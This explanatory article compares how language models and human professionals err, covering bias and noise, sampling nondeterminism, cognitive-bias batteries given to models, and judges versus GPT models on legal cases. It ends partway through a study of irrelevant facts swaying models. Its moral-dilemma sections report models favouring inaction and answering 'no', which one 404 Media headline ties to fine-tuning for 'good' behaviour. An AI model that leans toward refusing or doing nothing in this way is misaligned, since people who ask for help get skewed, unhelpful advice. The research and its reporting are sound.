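# How the errors of AI and human decision-makers differ, and whether AI errors are harder to predict or correct

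## What makes an error predictable or correctable

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now advise on decisions that judges, doctors, recruiters and officials used to make alone, and in some places they make those decisions. Both people and models make mistakes, but they may differ in how often they err, in which cases, in which direction, and how consistently. Together, these features make up a decision-maker's error profile. This profile matters to institutions because appeals, second signatures and spot checks all depend on some idea of where errors will occur.

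Two well-known claims about machine errors conflict. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Schneier and Sanders (2025) observe that people are fairly good at guessing where other people will make mistakes. Someone who fails one calculus problem will probably fail the next, will do worse when tired, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Casinos rotate their dealers and surgical staff count their instruments because they know such patterns in human error. Schneier and Sanders say that language models err at seemingly random times, without clustering by topic, and with the same confidence as when they are right. A model might be as likely to propose that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong. The essay gives examples but no counts of errors.

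Five years earlier, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan had been more hopeful. His New York Times column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compared two of his own studies. In the older one, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious résumés and found that a white-sounding name raised interview callbacks by 50 per cent. The work took months of faxing and waiting and could not show which firms were at fault, and nobody has found a good way to change the hiring managers. In the newer one, he and three colleagues examined a program that health systems use to pick out patients for extra care, which has affected roughly a hundred million people. It rated black patients as lower risk than equally sick white patients, because its designers had measured sickness by past spending and less money is spent on black patients. Removing the distortion would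 more than double the number of black patients who get the extra help. The researchers found this by running patient records through the program, and both they and its manufacturer built a corrected prototype.

Mullainathan's argument depends on "proper regulation", by which he meant stored data and a well-funded agency with trained auditors. He added that the United States did not have it. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein had also argued in a 2018 paper that the benefits depend on safeguards. The column still met resistance. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) described an opposing camp that thinks AI should not be used at all in some high-stakes decisions, an objection that easier repair does not address.

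The program in the hospital study was a risk score, which turns a patient's data into one number by a fixed calculation. A language model works differently, which affects both claims.

### How a language model reaches a decision

Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on sample instructions and answers or on people's ratings, to make it an assistant. After that, the weights stay the same until the developer issues a new version.

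An insurer that wants a decision on a claim sends the model a prompt containing the claim file and instructions. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one of these tokens and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete.

Every copy of a given version of a model has the same weights, so a thousand offices that use it are in effect consulting one assessor, and any bias that training produced will appear in all of them. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to find out which stage of training is responsible. They fine-tuned two small open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated this with three random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, and scored the results on 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same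 original training resembled each other more than models that shared only their fine-tuning data, and chance added a little variation. Fine-tuning still had a considerable effect. On one test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the developers' own fine-tuning had moved T5 from about zero to 0.50 and OLMo from about zero to −0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both models are tiny and old by 2026 standards, so the ranking of causes may not carry over to current models.

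Copies of a model usually agree because they share the same tendencies, but they can still disagree because the software normally picks each token at random, weighted by its probability. If the decisive token is "approve" with probability 0.6 and "refuse" with probability 0.4, the same file will be approved about six times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token.

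Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why. Computers round off when they add, so the order of the additions can change a sum slightly: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, the difference in rounding is enough to change which one the model picks. The company asked one model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New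 York City". With software that fixes the order of additions, all 1,000 were identical, though in a separate speed test the fix raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found the same instability in legal disputes, where it could do harm, unlike a changed answer about Feynman's birthplace. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, all since replaced, on 500 hard questions distilled from real court cases. When asked the same question repeatedly at temperature zero, each model sometimes named one party as the winner and sometimes the other.

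This undercuts an assumption that was common, and reasonable, before language models. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Frueh (2022) that algorithms have the great advantage of being "noise-free": give one the same problem twice and it returns the same answer. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, put "No Noise" in his subtitle. Both were right about risk scores. With a language model an institution has to buy that consistency with special software, and even then a reworded prompt may change the answer. (So may a reworded question in an opinion poll, as Schneier and Sanders concede.)

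### Bias, noise and what removes them

Systematic bias is the part of the error that goes in the same direction each time, so it does not average out. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on the same case, whether by different decision-makers or by the same one on different occasions. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, compares judgements to shots at a target. If a team's shots land close together but off the bull's-eye, a bystander can guess where the next one will land.

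For numerical judgements the two parts add up exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the average error, and variance, the measure of noise, is the average squared difference between each judgement and the mean judgement. The formula holds because each error is the sum of two differences, one between the judgement and the mean judgement and the other between the mean judgement and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging it over all judgements gives the variance, the squared bias and a cross term, which is zero because differences from a mean add up to zero.

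Suppose a claim is worth 100. Five human assessors value it at 80, 95, 105, 120 and 125. Their mean is 105, so the bias is 5, the variance is 270 and the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is 25 + 270 = 295. Five runs of a model return 112, 113, 115, 117 and 118. The bias is 15, the variance is 5.2 and the mean squared error is 225 + 5.2 = 230.2. The model does somewhat better on this measure and is far more consistent, but all five runs overvalue the claim.

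What an insurer can do about the error depends on which part dominates:

| | Human assessors | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One judgement | 295 | 230.2 |
| Average of five independent judgements | 79 | 226.0 |
| One judgement, known bias subtracted | 270 | 5.2 |
| Both | 54 | 1.0 |

Averaging five judgements divides the variance by five but does not change the bias, so it greatly reduces the people's error and barely reduces the model's. Subtracting the known offset mainly reduces the model's error. The figures for averages are expected errors for five new judgements from a pool with the same bias and variance.

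How much averaging people's judgments reduces error depends on how independent those judgments are. Olivier Sibony, co-author of *Noise*, described to Sperling-Magro and Fusaro in *Sounding the alarm on system noise* how a group drifts towards the boss's figure when the boss speaks first. If the assessors' deviations had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, averaging five of them would reduce the error only to 187.

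The requirement for subtraction is harder to meet, because someone must know the true values of enough past claims to estimate the offset. The researchers in the hospital study could do this because they had a measure of how sick the patients really were, apart from what had been spent on them. Often nobody has such a measure. Kahneman told Frueh that underwriters, who set insurance premiums, never learn whether a premium was right and grow more confident anyway.

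Noise is easier to measure because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. An organisation can run what Kahneman and his co-authors call a noise audit, giving the same realistic case to people who do the same job and looking at how much their answers vary. "If the judgements are variable, then the errors are variable," Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. But a noise audit would find little wrong with the model in the example, because its five answers lie within 6 of each other, compared with 45 for the people. About 98 per cent of the model's error is bias, which the audit cannot detect.

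The formula has limits, and Prospect's *Signal failure*, a mixed review of the book, complains that serious qualifications to its argument read like small print. In insurance claims, for example, squaring counts an overpayment of 20 the same as an underpayment of 20, although the first costs the insurer money and the second may lead to a lawsuit. The sum of two terms also does not hold in the same form for yes-or-no decisions, which are common.

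### The insurance audit

Kahneman came to the subject through an audit at an insurance company. The audit, held in 2015, had 48 underwriters price the same realistic cases (Wladawsky-Berger, 2021). The company's executives expected two competent underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent of their average premium, as quotes of 9,500 and 10,500 do. The typical difference was 55 per cent, as between quotes of 7,250 and 12,750. Among claims adjusters, who decide what the company pays out, the median difference was 43 per cent, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). One senior executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year. By the same measure, the five assessors in the worked example differ by only about 20 per cent, so the example understates how much human judgements vary.

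The book divides such scatter into level noise (some assessors are more generous than others), pattern noise (assessors react differently to particular cases) and occasion noise (the same assessor gives a different answer on another day). An insurer that sends every claim to one model with one prompt removes the first two and keeps some of the third. But the quirks behind pattern noise remain. One underwriter's unfounded suspicion of restaurants affects only the restaurants that underwriter handles, and a colleague who trusts restaurants too much errs in the other direction. A model with the same suspicion applies it to every restaurant that seeks cover, so what would have been noise among people becomes bias.

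### Three senses of each word

Predicting errors can mean knowing how often they occur, which kinds of case they occur in, or which individual decisions are likely to be wrong. An insurer that knows a model gets about 5 per cent of claims wrong can budget for the losses, but does not know which claims to check. If it also knows that the errors are concentrated in, for example, water damage to old buildings, it can send those claims to a person. To predict errors in individual claims, it needs a signal for each one, such as a stated confidence that is low when the answer is wrong. Stated confidence is useful for this only if the decision-maker is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy.

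"Correctable" is just as loose a term. Correcting a single decision means that someone notices the mistake and reverses it, either on appeal or by an override, which is a person's decision to depart from what the AI recommends. Correcting the decision-maker means changing how this underwriter, or this version of a model, will judge from now on. Correcting all later decisions means changing what the whole institution does, whoever or whatever decides. Retraining one underwriter leaves the other 47 as they were. If a single model makes the decisions, however, correcting it corrects nearly all later ones, at least until the developer replaces the version and somebody has to measure the offset again. A faulty correction to the model spreads to those decisions just as fast.

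Read this way, the two claims are compatible. Schneier and Sanders deny that anyone can foresee which kinds of cases, or which individual cases, a model will get wrong, and this could be true even if its overall error rate were stable. Mullainathan's point is about correcting the decision-maker and its later decisions, and the corrected hospital program did nothing for patients the old one had already passed over. A model could make errors that nobody foresees in individual cases and still have an average bias that an engineer can remove in an afternoon. Human judges can be predictable but hard to correct, since lawyers may know which judge is severe and be unable to do anything about it. American sentencing guidelines narrowed the differences between judges from the 1980s, but Kahneman told Nesterak that after the guidelines became advisory in 2005, the differences returned to roughly their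 old level and the judges were happier.

The arguments conflict over remedies. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times with slightly different wording and combining the answers, which helps if the errors vary between attempts. Mullainathan's remedy requires errors that repeat and follow a pattern someone can describe. Suppose a model values fire claims 15 too high and an equal number of flood claims 15 too low. Its average bias is zero, so subtracting the average changes nothing, and the squared error from bias is still 225 on every claim. An auditor who thinks of sorting the claims by cause can correct both groups. But if no one can name what distinguishes the overvalued claims from the undervalued ones, and the model repeats the same mistake whenever it is given the same file, neither asking again nor subtracting the average bias will help, and someone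 has to find the errors one file at a time.

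## Psychological tests of bias given to people and to models

For half a century psychologists have written short problems that bring out particular human biases, and researchers now use such problems to look for patterns in a model's errors. They give a problem to the model many times and to a sample of people, then compare the answers. Many of the problems come in two versions that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the wording. Answering the two versions differently shows a bias, even if nobody knows which answer is right. The tests therefore avoid the difficulty insurers face when they don't know what a claim was worth. But they are less realistic, because a five-line dilemma is very different from a claim file. Experiments in which professional judges and models decide the same cases come closer to real work.

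A model may share a human bias, have it more strongly than people do, lack it, or have a bias that people don't. Supervisors can use their experience with colleagues to guess at the biases a model shares with people, but that experience will mislead them where the model differs.

### Eight human biases in 45 models

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight familiar biases. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates, filled in each template 25 different ways, and phrased every scenario at five levels of detail, from a bare question to one with background facts and instructions to be objective. A program then classified about 2.8 million answers as biased or unbiased. The table gives an example of each bias and the share of biased answers, averaged over the models.

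| Bias | Example of a biased answer | Barest prompt | Fullest prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | Guessing Florida's population from a small traffic figure mentioned just before | 39% | 36% |
| Availability | Driving instead of flying because a friend's flight made an emergency landing | 28% | 13% |
| Confirmation | Asking for flu medicine after guessing flu, though the doctor sees signs of strep | 13% | 11% |
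| Framing | Preferring a surgeon with "83% success" to one with "11% mortality" | 53% | 45% |
| Interpretation | Taking unexplained laughter in a room as a good or bad sign | 45% | 36% |
| Overattribution | Rejecting an irritable job candidate without asking what is wrong | 33% | 46% |
| Prospect theory | Taking a sure 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average | 46% | 37% |
| Representativeness | Guessing that the therapist is the person in dress clothes, not the one in overalls | 56% | 52% |

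The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave biased answers 17.8 per cent of the time, and the worst, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 57.3 per cent. Both are now out of date. Within the Qwen2.5 family, bias fell with size up to a point, from 57 per cent at half a billion weights to 31 per cent at 32 billion, and was still 31 per cent at 72 billion. Knipper and colleagues also put the benefit of exceeding 32 billion weights at 39.5 per cent, but they describe this figure once as the share of cases in which bias falls and once as the largest fall. Training a model to reason before it answers helped mainly with framing. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, showed framing bias in 18 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for the ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

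More detail in the prompt reduced most of the biases but increased overattribution, perhaps because the extra text drew attention to the candidate's behaviour. So lengthening a model's instructions to make it more careful may reduce one bias and increase another.

No people took this test, so it shows that models give the answers psychologists associate with human bias, but not whether they do so more or less often than people. Some of the marking is disputable. Overalls are evidence that someone is an electrician, and a person who prefers a guaranteed 100 coins may simply dislike risk. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's mental shortcuts work well in many situations, so a model with a lower bias score may not make better decisions. A model that picked its answers at random would often pick the biased one, which probably accounts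 for part of the smallest models' high rates.

The battery does have the advantage of using new scenarios. A model's training data probably includes the classic experiments and textbook discussions of them. When tested on them, the model may give the textbook's correct answer and look less biased than it is, or repeat the typical human answer and look more biased.

### Predicting people's choices under mental load

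People become more biased when their minds are busy. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested whether models can reproduce this effect. Their 1,648 participants first talked to a chatbot. Some answered easy questions about topics such as their taste in music, while others did harder tasks, such as comparing four artists whose fees and ratings the chatbot described relative to one another. Each participant then faced one of six standard choices, three that test framing and three that test status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are.

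In one framing problem, participants chose between a safe and a risky plan whose outcomes the chatbot described in one of two ways. Assuming choices averaged an even split across the two wordings, the effect Pilli and Nallur measured equals a gap of about 10 percentage points between the wordings after the easy conversation and about 36 points after the hard one. The hard conversation also strengthened a framing effect in a choice between public transport and a car. It did not change status quo bias, which was strong in two of the three problems after either conversation.

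The researchers then gave several models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, each participant's demographic details and the transcript of the conversation, and asked what that person would choose. The predictions varied in accuracy from problem to problem but reproduced both the biases and their growth under load. The GPT-4 family matched people better than the newer GPT-5 did.

This study tests how well models imitate people, and in one version of the instructions the researchers told the models to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases". A model can predict how a tired underwriter will judge a claim without judging claims that way itself, so the study does not show whether a long, demanding conversation makes a model's own decisions more biased.

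### A stronger preference for inaction

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) has the most direct comparison of people with models. Its first study gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and many of these were adapted from earlier research or from history. The other nine involved a conflict between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

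Dolan (2025) reported in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, that the models endorsed doing nothing in the moral dilemmas more often than people did. This held whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so respect for rules can't explain it. People also show omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting, but the models showed it more strongly.

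In the nine problems about the common good, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did, which may partly reflect the same bias. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant doing nothing. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, these models would look far more generous than people, although they were no more willing to help when helping required action.

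Researchers separate a preference for inaction from a preference for an outcome by reversing what happens if nobody acts. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a driver who has hit a deer, which lies badly injured in the road. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend will do so only if the driver says to, and in the other, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. The first two rows of this table are the paper's questions. The third is an additional question that shows how to tell a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no".

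| If the driver does nothing | Question | Answer if one wants to end the suffering | Answer if one prefers inaction | Answer if one prefers "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The deer goes on suffering | Will you have your friend kill it? | Yes | No | No |
| The friend kills the deer | Will you stop your friend? | No | No | No |
| The deer goes on suffering | Will you leave the deer as it is? | No | Yes | No |

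Lee and colleagues gave 218 pairs of this kind to eight models and counted how often each answered "no" to both questions. The rates ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. In a supplementary test of five further models, the rate was 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 per cent for Grok 4.3. Larger models did better within each of three families; the rate for Llama 3.1, for example, fell from 49 per cent at 8 billion weights to 11 per cent at 70 billion. Despite its low rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash was often inconsistent in the opposite direction, answering "yes" to both questions in 23 per cent of pairs. When the eight models reasoned step by step, their average rate of double "no" fell from 30 to 14 per cent, while double "yes" rose from 6 to 14 per cent.

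These percentages are for hard cases, because the researchers kept only dilemmas on which a panel of simulated moral philosophers disagreed. On a random sample of all their dilemmas, the eight models averaged about 17 per cent. No people took this test either. The test also can't separate omission bias from a tendency to answer "no", since "no" means inaction in both questions.

### A preference for the word "no"

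Cheung and colleagues did separate a preference for inaction from a preference for answering "no". In a second, preregistered study (they had recorded its plan in advance), they gave 474 new participants and the models dilemmas reworded without changing the acts. 404 Media illustrates the method with someone who is on an important call while a roommate has a serious problem. "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" ask about the same choice, so anyone who answers "no" to the first should answer "yes" to the second. The models tended to answer "no" to both, so their advice on whether to help depended on which question the user asked. An earlier preprint by Cheung, Maier and Lieder names GPT-4o as an exception, and GPT-4o also had the lowest rate of double "no" among Lee and colleagues' five additional models. Some of what Lee and colleagues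 counted as a preference for inaction may therefore be a preference for the word "no".

The third study, with 491 participants, used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Cheung and colleagues again found both biases in the models. According to 404 Media, the gap between the two ways of asking was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

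People tend to agree with whatever a survey question proposes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for this tendency and found a bias towards answering "no" instead, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model. Correcting these models' answers for the human tendency to agree would therefore have increased the error. Braun already described the models tested as the previous generation.

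In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues traced the two biases to a stage of training by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that had only learned to predict text showed neither bias strongly. Nor did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The version its developer had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both. Maier told Dolan that training models towards what companies and users consider good behaviour had, paradoxically, induced the biases. The comparison covers a single model family and doesn't show which part of the fine-tuning caused the biases. The result also seems to conflict with Itzhak and colleagues' finding that original training matters more than fine-tuning, but they tested other biases, and which stage matters more probably differs from one bias to another.

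### Labels, order and typing errors

Some format changes that people would hardly notice can reverse a model's moral choices. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an experiment by Kazuhiro Takemoto in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. In one scenario, the car either runs over three elderly people crossing on a red light or swerves into a barrier and kills its three passengers, one of them a boy. Takemoto had concluded that most models shared important human preferences, such as saving people over pets and saving the larger group.

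Oh and Demberg first reproduced Takemoto's results for Llama 2 7B on 50,000 scenarios. When they changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model's preferences often reversed. They also found that Takemoto's scenarios had not spread the victims' characteristics evenly over the two labels, so a model that preferred one label would appear to prefer, say, younger victims. With balanced scenarios, some models chose more or less at random on several characteristics. The models were old and mostly small, but the objection applies to any test that uses a single format. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the wording and options that people had received, which seems the fairest possible comparison. Its main analysis could still confuse moral judgement with a preference for a label or a position, so the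 researchers ran supplementary checks.

Oh and Demberg also cite earlier work in which typos changed models' survey answers, though people are known to cope with typos. Including these results, the models' biases compare with people's as follows.

| Compared with people | Bias | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | Framing, anchoring, overattribution and others | Knipper and colleagues, 45 models, strength relative to people unknown |
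| Exaggerated | Preference for inaction | Cheung and colleagues, four models |
| Lacking | Habit of agreeing with survey questions | Braun, previous-generation models |
| Only in models, or far stronger | Answering "no" to opposite questions; changing with labels and typing errors | Cheung and colleagues; Oh and Demberg |

The biases in the last row support Schneier and Sanders, because nobody would guess from experience with people that relabelling an option changes the decision. But they are easy to find by testing, because anyone with access to the model can ask it the same question in two formats a thousand times.

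### Newer models and reasoning

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, repeated the yes–no test on ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with different amounts of reasoning. The study ran 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, many of them taken from Cheung and colleagues. Huang varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an act, which answer came first, and whether the labels were "yes" and "no" or neutral ones such as A and B. He also had each model rate the two courses of action on a scale, to estimate its opinion without a yes-or-no question.

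Every model still had some bias of this kind, but its form varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull towards "no" of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Of this, 0.70 came from the word itself and 0.21 from a preference for the option printed last, which in that format was "no". GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased when Huang asked the question both ways. With neutral labels, however, it had a pull of 0.42 towards whichever label expressed the affirmative answer, which an auditor who used only yes-or-no questions would have missed. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned towards the word "yes", so an office that kept correcting for an older Claude model's lean towards "no" after upgrading would have corrected in the wrong direction.

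Reasoning reduced the largest effects but did not remove all of them. It brought Sonnet 4.5's pull 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, the maximum amount of reasoning almost eliminated the preference for a position on the page but left the preference for a word in place. A user who asks for reasoning may not get it, since Sonnet 4.6 did none in 96.5 per cent of trials on the low setting. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning came closest to having no bias of this kind, but it favoured one option so strongly in these dilemmas that the test could hardly have revealed a bias.

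Wording affects a model's answer most when the model is nearly undecided, so a firm preference hides the bias. Huang found that a model's answers to opposite questions agreed when its ratings clearly favoured one course, but disagreed in a consistent direction when the ratings were close. Similarly, the models Oh and Demberg tested stayed accurate under every change of format when one option was plainly right. Errors caused by wording are therefore partly predictable, even in individual cases. A user can have a model rate both options first, then send the close cases to a person or ask the model for its decision in free text. In Huang's trials, nearly all such free-text answers chose one course, and two other models that read them agreed on which course had been chosen 99.3 per cent of the time. His evidence covers only 20 dilemmas, which may have been in the models' training data, and he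 did not run the trials on people.

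## Professionals and models deciding the same cases

Counting the errors that professionals and models make on realistic cases requires a standard for the right decision. Legal researchers usually use the decision the law requires. Recent models have easily outperformed federal judges by that standard, and much of the debate is now about whether the standard is a good one.

### A war-crimes appeal

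Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge read one of four versions and decided whether to affirm the lower court's decision. That decision either agreed or conflicted with a precedent (an earlier ruling on a similar point), and the file portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, which was legally irrelevant.

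The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges affirmed differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. In a survey, law professors predicted that the precedent would have the larger effect. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

Only about 15 judges saw each defendant. If the 45 per cent means percentage points, the margin of error is roughly 35 points either way, so sympathy probably did sway the judges, but the size of the effect is unclear. The study could also have missed an effect of precedent of 20 or 30 points. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) examined the question again with 299 judges from seven countries, including Brazil, China, Germany and the United States. These judges also set a prison sentence, and the researchers gave each of them a short, medium or long sentence as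 an anchor. The effect of precedent was barely detectable, and the researchers estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the anchor and of the defendant's irrelevant traits.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the original appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, which was the reverse of the judges' result. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, had reported the same pattern as the model's among 91 students from elite American law schools, who followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

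Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide like a judge, with little success. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they also told it to take sympathy into account. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but set them aside as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that the model Claude drafted from their paper and they lightly edited.

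The model may have failed to predict the judges' decisions because it learned about law from written opinions. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judges' opinions. But the judges in the experiment wrote about precedent while sympathy was swaying their decisions. Anyone who learned how courts work from such opinions would expect precedent to matter most, as the law professors did.

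### A car accident and two states' laws

The next comparison used a more ordinary case with a clearer answer. American courts sometimes have to decide which state's law governs a dispute, a question called choice of law. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case. Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, whose courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened, and others in South Dakota, whose courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Lawyers call Wyoming's approach a rule and South Dakota's, which leaves more to the judge, a standard.

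The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. Under South Dakota's standard, a shared home state normally settles the matter, so the two courts should reach opposite answers.

| Court | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wyoming | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

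About 77 per cent of the judges in Wyoming chose the law that the rule required, but fewer than half of those in South Dakota chose the law that the standard favoured. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so Klerman and Spamann concluded that they had at best weak evidence that the law mattered. They also varied which party deserved sympathy. This had no detectable effect this time, so sympathy evidently sways judges in some cases and not in others.

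The judges' departures from the law followed a pattern. In a summary posted by Lutzi (2023) on the blog Conflict of Laws, Klerman and Spamann wrote that judges in South Dakota tended to apply the place-of-accident rule, which had prevailed in America before the 1960s. They also found some bias towards plaintiffs in both courts. In a 2021 version of the paper, they noted that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap damages. Someone who knew about these habits could have predicted fairly well in which versions of the case judges would depart from the law.

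In a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the car accident case. GPT-5 chose the legally correct law every time, under both the rule and the standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did too, but some other models did not. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally made factual and legal mistakes.

The comparison probably favors the models. In a real court, a judge can ask a clerk to research a technical question like this one, and the losing party can appeal. GPT-5 may also have been trained on Klerman and Spamann's paper, which explains the right answers and was published well before the model came out.

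### Whether departing from the law is an error

*Silicon Formalism* follows Klerman and Spamann in defining an error as a departure from the law. This definition suits formalists, who think judges should apply legal rules strictly. Legal realists hold that fairness and circumstances also shape decisions, and many think they should.

A formalist would say the judges in the war-crimes appeal failed at their job, because defendants whose cases are legally identical should get the same decision. Spamann and Klöhn accordingly label the effect of sympathy as bias. The judges didn't mention sympathy, which makes the problem worse, because a defendant or an appeal court can't challenge an unwritten reason. But the precedent was weak, so a judge who declined to follow it was not clearly wrong.

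Posner leans the other way. In his lecture, he pointed out that law students apply the law as rigidly as the models do, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In the blog post, Posner and Saran argue that if experienced judges are better at the job than students, a model that decides like a student lacks something, perhaps the ability to see when following precedent would be unjust. Departures from the law would then be part of good judging. They also suggest using AI where strict application of rules is desirable and emotion might cloud a judge's judgement, though they doubt there are many such cases. In the paper, they don't decide whether GPT-4o was a better or a worse judge. They write that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about the nature of law that have defeated scholars for centuries.

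The argument from law students is weaker than it looks, because judges may be better than students at assessing witnesses or running a trial and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. *Silicon Formalism* argues more carefully that a judge who departs from the surface meaning of a standard may be using the discretion the standard allows. That could excuse many of the decisions in South Dakota, but not anyone's mistakes about the facts or the nearly one quarter of judges in Wyoming who departed from a rule that left them little discretion.

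Most of the Wyoming judges followed the rule. A realist might argue that some of the others wanted to spare an injured plaintiff a cap on damages. But if the departures came from a shared sense of justice, judges with the same file would mostly depart from the rule together. When they split, the litigant's result depends on which judge gets the case, and that variation is noise even if one of the two decisions is wise.

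On either view, the models' behaviour in these two cases is easier to predict than the judges'. If the written law is sometimes unjust, a strictly formalist model will err by following it in exactly those cases, which a court could send to a person. Changing the model's behaviour is harder, at least through instructions, since GPT-4o kept ignoring sympathy after Posner and Saran told it not to.

Posner's further objection concerns accountability more than accuracy. He says that models produce plausible legal arguments, but that it isn't clear whether those arguments produced the decision. The judges' written reasons in the war-crimes appeal had the same problem, since they left out the factor that seems to have mattered most. Posner still wants humans to decide close cases, and told his audience, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

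### Irrelevant facts that do sway models

Models are not always so strict. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with a counterfactual audit, which changes one detail of a case and checks whether the decision changes. The researchers started from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. Their legal experts listed 65 characteristics that should not affect a sentence, with 161 possible values in total, which made 177,100 versions of the cases. Some characteristics concern the defendant or the victim, such as sex, ethnicity and education, and others concern the proceedings, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers left out crimes for which a detail might be legally relevant, such as taking bribes, where the defendant's occupation matters.

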